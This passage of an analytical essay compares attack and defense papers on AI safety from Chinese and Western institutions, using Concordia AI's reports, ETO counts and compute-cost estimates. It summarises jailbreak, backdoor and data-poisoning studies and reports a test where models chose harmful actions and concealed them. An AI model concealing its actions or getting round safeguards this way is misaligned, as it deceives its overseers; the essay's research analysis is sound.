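| Attacks as a share of all safety papers | 18 / 100 | 18% |
| Attacks per defense, robustness papers only | 18 / 12 | 1.50 |
| Attacks per defense, if half the alignment papers are also defenses | 18 / 32 | 0.56 |

All three figures correctly describe the same papers, but a reader could cite the 1.50 as evidence that Chinese groups favor attacks, or the 18% or the 0.56 as evidence of the opposite.

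How many alignment papers count as defenses is a matter of judgment. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a method from Microsoft's laboratory in China for adding safety guidelines to a model's inputs, and several papers on removing information that models have learned. These fit the definition of a defense reasonably well. But the alignment category also includes a Fudan method for adapting AI agents to changing social norms, and a Tsinghua paper on why agents should respect limits on time and money. Keeping an agent within a budget isn't what people usually mean by a defense against attacks.

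### The robustness papers

The 2024 edition highlights four papers under robustness, all of which attack or stress-test models. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied backdoor attacks against AI agents and had substantial success with agents that shop online or use software tools. A Tsinghua group and RealAI tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood attacks through images. The Tsinghua group also developed a jailbreak attack on systems in which several models work together. The fourth paper, which Concordia AI attributes to Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents a framework for testing whether safety training carries over to an unfamiliar type of input.

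These four attack papers are the report's best evidence that Chinese groups favor attacks, but they are weak evidence. In Zhang's worldwide sample, about 55% of the papers were attacks. At that rate, four papers drawn at random would all be attacks about 9% of the time. If there were two attacks for each defense, the chance would be about 20%, or roughly twice as high.

Even that overstates the evidence, because Concordia AI chose the four papers as notable examples, and an attack on a famous chat model may be easier to feature than a small improvement to a filter. Two of the four come from the same Tsinghua group and one comes from a state laboratory, so universities contributed three papers, from two institutions.

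Chinese laboratories were already known for robustness research before these papers appeared. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of the 2023 edition of Concordia AI's report, credits them with "internationally notable research on robustness". Robustness research includes both attacks and defenses, so this reputation does not imply that they favor attacks.

### What the database leaves out

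The database excludes research on smaller models. According to Concordia AI, this is part of the reason interpretability made up a much smaller share of the papers than other research directions, since much interpretability work uses models below the frontier. The same rule would exclude most older robustness research, because researchers usually tested those attacks and defenses on image classifiers and other small systems.

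It is hard to tell whether the missing research on small models contains more attacks or more defenses. The 2021 review of data poisoning found more papers on attacks alone than on defenses alone, but the SoK paper on certified robustness cited mostly defenses. The database would omit a Chinese group that worked for years on image classifiers, whether the group proved that they resist small changes or found ways to fool them.

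Excluding most AI security research also has a mixed effect. Work on the physical security of computing facilities would mostly be defensive. Data security research is more balanced, since it includes both attacks that extract private records and techniques that protect them.

Overall, these exclusions probably make Chinese research look less attack-heavy than it is. Security papers worldwide contain more attacks than defenses, while the largest category in the database is alignment, where attacks are uncommon. Adding the missing security papers would therefore tend to raise the number of attacks per defense, but it would tend to do so for Western universities too. The exclusions therefore do not show that Chinese universities differ from Western ones.

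For the robustness papers alone, the bias could go the other way, making Chinese robustness research look more attack-heavy than it is. Concordia AI includes only work on large models, which favors newer topics such as jailbreaks and attacks on agents. If attacks do come first in a young field, this selection leaves out some of the older topics where defenses have had time to accumulate.

Even if someone labeled every paper, the database would also be too small to reliably detect modest differences. Suppose half of its roughly 270 papers up to December 2024 were attacks or defenses, and a Western database of the same size existed. A comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a Chinese attack-to-defense ratio twice the Western one, but it would often miss a smaller difference.

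### Twelve papers from Concordia AI's newsletter

Concordia AI's newsletter also describes selected papers. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) features seven from January to March 2025, and *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) adds five from March and April. Concordia AI does not label them as attacks or defenses. The labels below are based on its descriptions and the earlier definitions of attack, defense and benchmark papers. Papers that fit none of these definitions are labeled "other".

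| Issue | Subject | Where the authors work | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Training a model to separate legitimate from harmful chemistry requests | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Defense |
| 19 | Whether AI agents choose catastrophic actions in simulated crises | Tsinghua University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Benchmark, arguably attack |
| 19 | Supervising very capable AI through critiques of critiques | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xiaohongshu | Other |
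| 19 | Using debate to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one | Alibaba | Other |
| 19 | The internal structure of refusal | City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology, Microsoft | Other, arguably attack |
| 19 | Protection against jailbreaks spread over several messages | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Defense |
| 19 | Detecting unsafe prompts from a model's internal activity | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Defense |
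| 20 | Safety of reasoning models that handle images | University of Science and Technology of China, two universities in Singapore | Benchmark, arguably attack |
| 20 | How models represent Chinese social values | Beijing Foreign Studies University | Other |
| 20 | Adapting models to individual users' preferences | Renmin University of China, Ant Group | Other |
| 20 | Connecting preference training with forgetting | Zhejiang University, Hangzhou Dianzi University | Other, arguably defense |
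| 20 | Cultural values in language models | Tsinghua University | Benchmark |

The twelve papers include three defenses, three benchmarks, six other papers and no clear attacks. The sample is too small for a meaningful ratio of attacks to defenses, and several labels are uncertain. The labels for the last three papers are the least reliable because Concordia AI lists those papers by title only.

The three papers marked "arguably attack" show how much the labels depend on judgment. For the paper on simulated crises, researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. According to Concordia AI, many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them, even without malicious instructions. Demonstrating this misbehavior brings the paper close to the definition of an attack, but its main contribution seems to be the test itself.

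The study of reasoning models is also a borderline case. Researchers compared five open models that reason about images with the simpler models they came from, and Concordia AI reports that jailbreaks were 37.44% more likely to succeed on the reasoning models. They also released a toolkit for safety evaluation, so "benchmark" seems a better label than "attack". A reviewer who counted all three borderline papers as attacks would find as many attacks as defenses in the table, while a stricter reviewer would find no attacks.

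The absence of clear attacks also reflects how the editors chose the papers. Concordia AI selected the seven papers in issue 19 to illustrate three themes, which were AI that can be used for both good and harm, supervision of very capable systems, and the internal workings of models. None of these themes was robustness. But in its review of 2024, Concordia AI expected Chinese researchers to keep writing many papers on robustness, including on jailbreaking. The newsletter could therefore feature few attacks even if Chinese universities were publishing many.

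Affiliations also complicate a comparison of universities. Only four of the 12 papers come from mainland Chinese universities alone. Another six have authors at a mainland university and at a company, a state-backed laboratory, or a university in Hong Kong or Singapore. The other two have no university authors. Counting only papers written entirely at mainland universities would leave just one of the three defenses, the one from Xi'an Jiaotong.

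### Defenses developed at Chinese universities

Chinese universities clearly do publish defenses, and some of them go well beyond adding another filter.

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that certain attention heads in models that handle both images and text respond to unsafe prompts. Attention heads are components that determine which parts of the input affect each step of a model's processing. The researchers built a detector that uses those heads to flag a malicious input before the model answers. According to Concordia AI's summary, this reduced the attack success rate from 80% to under 5% while leaving the model useful for ordinary requests.

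A detector can achieve figures like those against existing attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it, is a stronger test. In the study of refusal, researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft found that one main internal pattern dominates refusal, with smaller patterns for related behavior such as role-play. Concordia AI reports their claim that studying these patterns can reveal ways around a model's safety training, which means that knowledge of a model's internals can help attackers as well as defenders.

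Another defense, mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, targets jailbreaks spread over several messages. Each message may look harmless, so a filter that checks them one at a time can miss the overall aim. The researchers train a model to keep harmful and safe content clearly separated in its internal representations. They say this strengthens protection without making the model refuse more harmless requests, which is a common side effect of safety training.

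Unlearning is a broader line of defense that tries to remove knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak has less to extract. Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal what it knows, but may leave the knowledge where a jailbreak can still reach it. Fudan University was among the early Chinese contributors to unlearning research, and Concordia AI reports that several papers in 2024 used unlearning specifically against jailbreaks. Two other Chinese studies that year tried to prevent malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards.

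More recent work includes security for AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the response to security problems in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became widely used in 2026. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework covering the agent's whole life cycle. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and a government-affiliated research academy disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. The disclosure is an attack contribution in the broad sense and the patch is a defense, so the label would again depend on which part the reviewer thought more important.

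These examples show that Chinese universities publish defenses as well as attacks. They do not show how often Chinese researchers publish defenses, because Chinese universities publish so much that one could find several good examples of almost any kind of research.

### Large output and the number of attacks

China can also seem to favor attacks because it publishes so many papers. In 2024, the database grew at a rate of 18 papers a month, or 216 a year. If one in four presented an attack, that would make 54 attack papers, about one a week. Someone who saw only those papers would not know whether the same year's papers also included 54 defenses or 108.

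The number of attacks can differ greatly between countries that have identical ratios. Suppose one country publishes 1,000 attack and defense papers and another publishes 250, both with Zhang's worldwide ratio of 1.24 attacks per defense:

| | Attacks | Defenses | Surplus of attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country | 554 | 446 | 108 | 1.24 |
| Smaller country | 138 | 112 | 26 | 1.24 |

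The larger country publishes about four times as many attacks as the smaller one, and its surplus of attacks over defenses is also about four times as large. This could make its researchers look unusually interested in breaking models.

A new jailbreak of a well-known chat model is also likely to attract more attention than a new way to prevent one.

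## How Western universities compare

No published study appears to count attack and defense papers separately for Western universities, or to compare those counts with Chinese ones. Studies that analyze publication records in bulk come close but have other aims. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) uses 410 publications from two large citation indexes to trace the field's growth, main venues, most-cited papers and themes. None of its six research questions concerns countries.

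Singh and Gupta's collection would also be a poor basis for an attack-to-defense ratio. Every paper had to match a term such as "jailbreak", "prompt injection" or "data leakage", and they did not screen the results by hand. A paper on blocking jailbreaks matches "jailbreak" just as well as a paper on a new jailbreak, while a defense paper that uses the term "guardrail" instead may not match at all. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), covers where academic papers on responsible AI come from. But responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability, so those figures are of little use for comparing attacks and defenses.

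### How much each country works on attacks and defenses

The most useful country figures come from ETO's online research almanac. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* covers the field that studies hostile inputs to AI models, including both attacks and defenses. ETO's *AI safety* covers safety research as a whole. Both pages count English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 under ETO's any-author rule. Dividing the first count by the second shows how strongly each country leans toward adversarial research:

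| Country | Adversarial machine learning articles | AI safety articles | Adversarial articles per safety article |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3,848 | 2,327 | 1.65 |
| China | 8,984 | 6,772 | 1.33 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 1,186 | 0.85 |
| Canada | 867 | 1,486 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 2,471 | 0.57 |
| United States | 6,064 | 11,829 | 0.51 |
| Germany | 905 | 2,588 | 0.35 |

China leans toward adversarial research about 2.6 times as strongly as the United States does. The gap is only slightly smaller among highly cited articles, where the figures are 1.18 for China and 0.52 for the United States. India leans further than China, and Australia is about midway between Germany and China, so the difference is not simply between China and everyone else.

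The difference also appears at individual universities. Tsinghua has 384 adversarial articles and 588 safety articles, or 0.65 adversarial articles per safety article. Western universities each have at most 204 adversarial articles, because none is among ETO's top ten organizations for adversarial machine learning and the tenth has 204. Carnegie Mellon University has 646 safety articles, so its ratio is at most 0.32. The ratio for the University of California, Berkeley, is at most 0.50. Tsinghua's ratio is therefore at least twice Carnegie Mellon's and at least 1.3 times Berkeley's.

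None of these figures is an attack-to-defense ratio, because adversarial machine learning includes both kinds of paper. They could still explain why Chinese research seems attack-heavy. If every adversarial article were either an attack or a defense, and both countries had Zhang's worldwide ratio of 1.24 attacks per defense, China would have about 73 attacks and 59 defenses for every 100 AI safety articles, and the United States about 28 and 23. A reader who follows safety research would see proportionally far more attacks from China than from the United States, even though both countries had the same attack-to-defense ratio.

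China's lead in this field is fairly recent. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by how they cite one another and found three clusters with substantial robustness research, totaling 6,154 papers. The largest consisted almost entirely of work on creating adversarial examples and defending against them. American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones in these clusters through 2020. Chinese researchers were much further behind in interpretability than in robustness, so their preference for robustness was already visible. In ETO's later data, the number of Chinese adversarial articles grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while the number of American ones fell by 9%.

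ETO's numbers are estimates, since a machine learning model classifies which articles are about AI safety. The data or the labels have probably also changed between updates. ETO's earlier analysis implied roughly 13,500 American safety articles for 2018 to 2023, but the newer page lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though American safety research grew over that period. Using the higher number would lower the American figure from 0.51 to 0.45 and widen the gap with China.

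### Looking up who invented each method

A more direct approach would start from a list of known attacks and defenses and look up which institutions each one came from. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues at the University of Connecticut and elsewhere, provides one such list. They tested 20 jailbreak attacks and nine defenses on 11 models.

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of this list by country, and the list is too short to answer the question anyway. Even if the methods were split almost evenly between Chinese and Western universities, with none from companies, the Chinese attack-to-defense ratio would have to be about five times the Western one before the 95% interval for the relative difference excluded 1. Most of this imprecision comes from having only nine defenses.

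*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) has a longer list, with 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses. That is 1.84 attacks per defense, near the upper end of the ordinary range for the field. If Chinese and Western universities had each developed half of these methods, the Chinese ratio would have to be at least 1.85 times the Western one for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true Chinese ratio were 2.4 times the Western one, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any methods that came from companies or other countries would make the comparison less precise.

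The same work shows how much screening can change a count. Its literature search found 271 candidate studies or methods related to attacks and 88 related to defenses, a ratio of 3.08. The reviewers then removed duplicates and out-of-scope work and grouped the rest into distinct methods, which reduced the number of attacks by 57% but the number of defenses by only 28%.

Researchers could mistake this effect for a national difference if they screened Chinese and Western work differently. Suppose the two groups had produced identical work, but someone compared raw Chinese search results with a screened list of Western methods. If screening had the same effect as it did here, the Chinese ratio would appear to be 1.67 times the Western one. Both lists therefore need the same screening, preferably by people who cannot see the authors' institutions.

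Lists of this kind also favor well-known methods, because reviewers are more likely to find and include them. American articles on adversarial machine learning average 43.3 citations and Chinese ones 25.9, so these lists may leave out more Chinese work. That would distort the ratio of ratios only if the difference in fame between attack and defense papers varied by country. For example, if Chinese attacks became famous more easily than Chinese defenses but Western papers showed no such difference, the list would overstate the share of attacks among Chinese papers.

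### Chinese universities and Western companies

People who follow AI safety may associate Western defenses mainly with companies, such as Meta (Llama Guard), Nvidia (NeMo Guardrails) and Anthropic (Constitutional AI). Comparing these defenses with jailbreak papers from Tsinghua or Peking University would mix differences between companies and universities with differences between the West and China.

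Comparing Chinese universities with Western companies, or with Western universities and companies combined, could be badly misleading. Suppose universities publish 90 attacks and 60 defenses in China and the same numbers in the West, a ratio of 1.5, while companies publish 20 attacks and 40 defenses in each place, a ratio of 0.5. China and the West would not differ, but the ratio for Chinese universities would be three times that for Western companies. It would also be 1.36 times the ratio for Western universities and companies combined, which would have 110 attacks and 100 defenses.

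In a full count of papers, the distortion would probably be smaller, because companies write only a small part of the literature. The article counts of the five American companies in ETO's top ten companies for adversarial machine learning add up to 451, or about 7% of the American total. If the American ratio were 1.24 and all 451 articles were defenses, removing them would raise the ratio to about 1.49. Excluding smaller companies could raise it further, but assuming that large companies publish only defenses already exaggerates their effect.

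Companies also publish attacks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a backdoor, and that this number stayed about the same for larger models. Their paper counts as an attack paper under the definitions used here.

Western companies are most fairly compared with Chinese companies, which also lean toward adversarial research. ETO credits Tencent with 128 adversarial articles and, on its safety page, 162 safety articles, a ratio of 0.79. Alibaba has 125 of each, a ratio of 1.00. The ratio is 0.43 for Microsoft and 0.50 for IBM. If Chinese companies and universities share this lean, university life alone can't fully explain it. However, the company and university figures are not independent, because an article with authors at both Tencent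 and Tsinghua counts toward both organizations' totals.

Xia and colleagues found that companies dominated early language-model research, helped by their computing power and private data. By 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A comparison of leading institutions would therefore cover mostly companies in the early years and more universities later. It would also need to exclude the universities in Singapore and Hong Kong.

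### Defenses that companies keep private

Published papers also don't fully show how companies protect their models. Zhang argues that companies have strong reasons to build defenses but little reason to describe them in detail, since the methods may be proprietary. Outside researchers who find a weakness in a company's product have more reason to describe it, because they can publish the finding as a paper. The public literature can therefore contain many attacks and few defenses even if companies use plenty of defenses.

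Zhang's example comes from a review by Nayan and colleagues of model extraction, which means copying a model without permission, from users' own devices. They wrote that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. Zhang takes this as a sign that little of what companies do reaches the public record, not as proof that such defenses don't exist.

Some looser evidence suggests that companies have become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The fall makes it harder to treat companies' publications as a full record of their work, though it doesn't show that they are publishing fewer defenses.

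Companies' private defenses do not directly affect a comparison of universities, because neither side's university count would include them. They could affect it indirectly if companies hire professors and students who would otherwise have published defenses at a university. Suppose a group of Western universities would have published 100 attacks and 80 defenses, but companies hire the researchers behind 20 of those defenses before they publish. The universities' ratio of attacks to defenses rises from 1.25 to 1.67, although the same researchers are doing the same work. If such hiring were more common in the West than in China, it would make Western universities look more attack-heavy and could hide a real Chinese surplus of attacks. If it were more common in China, it would have the opposite effect.

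Paper counts also miss fixes that nobody writes up. If a university group publishes a jailbreak and the company that owns the model repairs the weakness without a paper, the literature gains one attack and no defense, though the system is now safer. This can happen wherever the group is based. A Chinese paper on an American model, for example, may lead to a repair in the United States that no country's paper count includes.

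### Attacks and defenses from Western universities

Publishing attacks on AI models did not begin in China. Toner and Acharya identify the most cited papers in their robustness clusters as two that first introduced adversarial examples. The earlier paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), had authors at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. It showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a completely wrong answer, such as confidently labeling a school bus as an ostrich.

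Two of the same researchers and a new collaborator followed it with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), which offered a possible reason for the weakness. The 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022. Much of the later research on image classifiers, in China and elsewhere, builds on these two papers.

Carnegie Mellon University in the US also led one of the best-known attack papers on chat models, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), with co-authors at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. It showed that software could generate jailbreaks automatically, and that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models often worked on commercial chat models too. The second finding mattered because keeping a model's parameters secret had seemed to offer some protection.

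Carnegie Mellon has also produced influential defenses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a paper from the university and Bosch, gave a way to prove that small changes to an image would not alter a classifier's output, and it worked on much larger models than most earlier proof methods did. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, is an author of both this paper and the 2023 attack, so classifying his group as attack or defense based on either paper alone would make little sense.

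### Papers with authors in China and the West

Counting joint papers for both sides usually narrows the gap between the two ratios, but the effect is harder to predict if joint papers lean more toward attacks than either side's own work does. This could happen if researchers mostly collaborate on attacks they want to test against many models.

Suppose that Chinese universities on their own publish 120 attacks and 80 defenses, and Western universities on their own publish 100 of each. Together they publish another 60 attacks and 20 defenses. A Chinese student is the first author of three-quarters of the joint papers, and a Western professor is the last author of three-quarters, with the same proportions for attacks and defenses. ("Chinese" and "Western" here refer to where a person works.)

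| Rule for joint papers | Chinese ratio | Western ratio | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Count them for both sides | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Give half of each paper to each side | 1.67 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Assign by first author | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Assign by last author | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The Chinese ratio of attacks to defenses is 1.26 to 1.59 times the Western ratio, depending on the rule used to count joint papers. Both ratios rise when joint papers are included, because those papers have three attacks for each defense. Under the first-author rule, most of these papers count as Chinese, which makes the difference look larger, while under the last-author rule most count as Western, which makes it look smaller. A study that reported results under only one rule could therefore mislead readers even if it labeled every paper correctly.

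Counting joint papers for both sides also affects the margin of error. The usual formula assumes that the four counts are independent, but here the same 80 papers appear on both sides. Some of the chance variation therefore cancels out. Write J_A and J_D for the numbers of joint attacks and joint defenses, and use the earlier notation for the four totals. The variance of the logarithm of R is then approximately

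1/A₁ + 1/D₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/D₂ − 2J_A/(A₁A₂) − 2J_D/(D₁D₂)

In the example, ignoring the overlap gives a 95% interval for R of about 0.96 to 1.90. Allowing for the overlap narrows the interval to between just above 1 and about 1.81, which makes the result statistically significant.

It is unclear how many AI safety papers are written jointly by Chinese and Western universities. ETO's country totals count joint papers on both sides but do not show how many there are. None of the 12 papers from Concordia AI's newsletter lists a Western university. The 12 are not a random sample, and even if they were, finding no joint papers among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about one in five.

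Any count also has to use authors' institutions, not their names or nationalities, so a paper by a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley counts as Western. Counting by surname would credit China with work by Chinese researchers in American laboratories, which would inflate its totals for both attacks and defenses. Some authors list two institutions, for example after a year as a visiting student, so even a single-author paper can count as a joint paper under some rules.

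## Research cost and computing power

A researcher can demonstrate an attack by sending requests to an existing model. Many defenses require retraining the model, repeating the attacks on the new version and checking that it still handles ordinary requests well. If Chinese universities have less money and computing power than Western ones, their researchers might choose more often to write about attacks, which are cheaper to study.

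### Why a defense can cost more

Zhang makes this argument without singling out any country. Showing that a system can fail is often work for academics, but making it robust can become work for industry. For example, a university laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the device that runs it, using fairly accessible, off-the-shelf equipment. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware or building noise into a production system, and the laboratory has no product in which to install such a fix.

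Much of that extra cost is for engineering work, which more computing power would not replace. Zhang's argument therefore implies that universities everywhere, including well-equipped ones, publish more attacks than defenses.

### A worked example

The cost of computing is easier to estimate. AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* gives a recent Chinese price, based on procurement records that Reuters reviewed. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an agreed to pay 441,700 yuan to rent a server with eight H200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, for seven months. The school wanted the server for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing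 model).

If the server runs around the clock, this comes to about 10.8 yuan per GPU-hour (one GPU working for one hour). That is about $1.59 at the exchange rate used by Fortune (2026), which converts 2 trillion yuan to $294 billion.

Suppose a researcher tests an attack with 500 forbidden requests and tries each one 20 times. At 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per try, the test uses 10 million tokens. If the researcher attacks an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and one H200 GPU processes a conservative estimate of 1,000 tokens a second, the test takes 2.8 hours and costs 30 yuan, or about $4.40. Developers of commercial models usually charge by the token, so each dollar they charge per million tokens would add $10 to the cost of the test.

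A defender might fine-tune the same model on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. An H200 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, would take 2.9 hours. One round of fine-tuning therefore takes about as much computing time as one test of an attack.

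The costs diverge because a defense paper needs more repetition. Suppose an attack paper compares its new method with four earlier ones on five models, which takes 25 tests. A defense paper tries five versions of its training on three models, then tests each of the 15 results against ten attacks and once for usefulness. If all the models and tests are the same size as before, the totals are:

| | Training runs | Tests | GPU-hours | Cost |
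|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack paper | 0 | 25 | 69 | 750 yuan ($110) |
| Defense paper | 15 | 165 | 502 | 5,420 yuan ($800) |

The defense paper costs about seven times as much, but training accounts for only 9% of its GPU-hours. The rest go to testing, because reviewers expect a defense to work against many attacks and on several models without making the models less useful. Both totals are small for a research project, and the Xi'an contract would cover about 80 such defense papers. Failed experiments, which papers seldom report, could multiply the cost of either kind of paper several times.

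Memory may be a bigger obstacle than GPU-hours. Standard fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 224 gigabytes for this model, while running the model takes about 28 gigabytes. A single H200 has 141 gigabytes, which is enough for the attack but not for the fine-tuning, unless the researcher saves memory by training only a small added component.

### Cheap defenses and expensive attacks

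Some defenses need no training. A filter that flags improbable text can use an existing model, and adding safety guidelines to a model's input costs almost nothing. Zhang gives the example of gradient inversion, where simple software changes, such as storing numbers less precisely, can block some attacks. But these changes need careful tuning to avoid making the model much less accurate.

Some attacks require a lot of computation. Showing that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor meant training models of several sizes. An automated search for a working jailbreak may run a model many thousands of times.

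Earlier research also suggests that training costs are not the main reason attacks outnumber defenses. Attack papers had a similar surplus in the 2021 review of data poisoning, when much of the research used models small enough to train on a few GPUs. If training costs were the main reason, the surplus should have been smaller then.

### Computing power at Western universities

Western academics are short of computing power too. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so it probably reached few researchers in mainland China, where Twitter is blocked.

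Four H200s would finish the computation for the example defense paper in just over five days. Four older GPUs running at a third of the speed would take about 16 days. A typical respondent could therefore carry out the project, but might have to wait for a turn on shared machines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes significant delays on shared university computers. Some academics use much larger company clusters through joint projects and internships, but they cannot always publish the results.

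The workshop report also notes that academics can pay to use models such as GPT-4 but cannot get the models themselves. This limits defenses more than attacks. An outside researcher can test jailbreaks on a commercial model, or put a filter in front of it, but cannot try out a new way of training it.

Access to computing power varies widely among researchers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked language-technology researchers how many GPUs they could use, and 229 answered. Of these, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 had access to about 86% of all the GPUs reported. People at large companies had more than academics, and students had the fewest. A comparison of Chinese and Western averages could therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included a few groups with very many GPUs.

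American academics get some public help. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and other resources, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

### Computing power at Chinese universities

Purchasing records give a partial view of Chinese universities' computing power. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million.

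Reuters's records for 2026 show similarly small purchases. According to Hindustan Times, Shenzhen University bought three H100s, an earlier high-end Nvidia chip, for 769,800 yuan. Beihang University bought four A800s, a less powerful model, for 489,000 yuan. The purchasing records are not comparable with the survey's figures, although these quantities resemble what one Western academic can typically use. The records leave out chips that universities already owned, Chinese-made chips and unpublished purchases, while the survey measured what one person could use, including shared equipment.

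Since 2022, US export controls have made the most advanced AI chips harder to obtain legally in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced AI chips. Universities on the US trade blacklist, including Northwestern Polytechnical, remained under separate restrictions.

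In November 2026 the same agency tightened control over rented computing power. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced GPUs to any data center, wherever it is, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue.

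A typical safety project is far below that threshold. The eight GPUs in the Xi'an contract are about 1% of it. But the rule appears to count a data center's combined service to Chinese companies, so large customers could push the center over the threshold and disrupt service to small ones.

The larger effect on universities is probably indirect. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate that overseas data centers supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. If those firms have to move their work home, they will compete with universities for domestic machines, which are already scarce. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing has withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 of them from Hong Kong. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and some buyers must wait more than a year for the latest chips.

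Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that this falls far short of demand. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) relays practitioners' view that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Researchers also have to spend time adapting models to run on them. That could discourage small university groups, which have few engineers, though it would slow research on attacks against locally run models as well as research on defenses.

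Several Chinese contacts at the same conference argued that chip restrictions leave AI developers with fewer resources for safety testing. They want Washington to ease the restrictions, so they have an interest in blaming them. They were also talking about companies that train very large models, and university research on defenses usually needs much less computing power. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education technology firm says that even companies training their own specialized models don't need very high-end computing power.

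The shortage may also ease. China plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, according to Fortune, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. It is unclear how much of that capacity universities will get.

### Money for Chinese safety research

In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is material, and that independent work there has "basically no money". He describes doctoral study in the field as underfunded, with only a handful of jobs afterward. He estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety.

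Corvino attributes much of the contrast to charity rules. Chinese charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and donors tend to support established causes such as health and education. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, so Chinese safety groups would have less donation money available to them even if donors became interested.

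These figures are a poor guide to university funding, because universities depend mainly on the state for research money. Some years ago, Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, but this may be out of date. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that the available donation figures do not show how much independent safety researchers receive. It also reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and that 20 of the 28 key research groups were at universities. University research has evidently grown despite scarce philanthropy.

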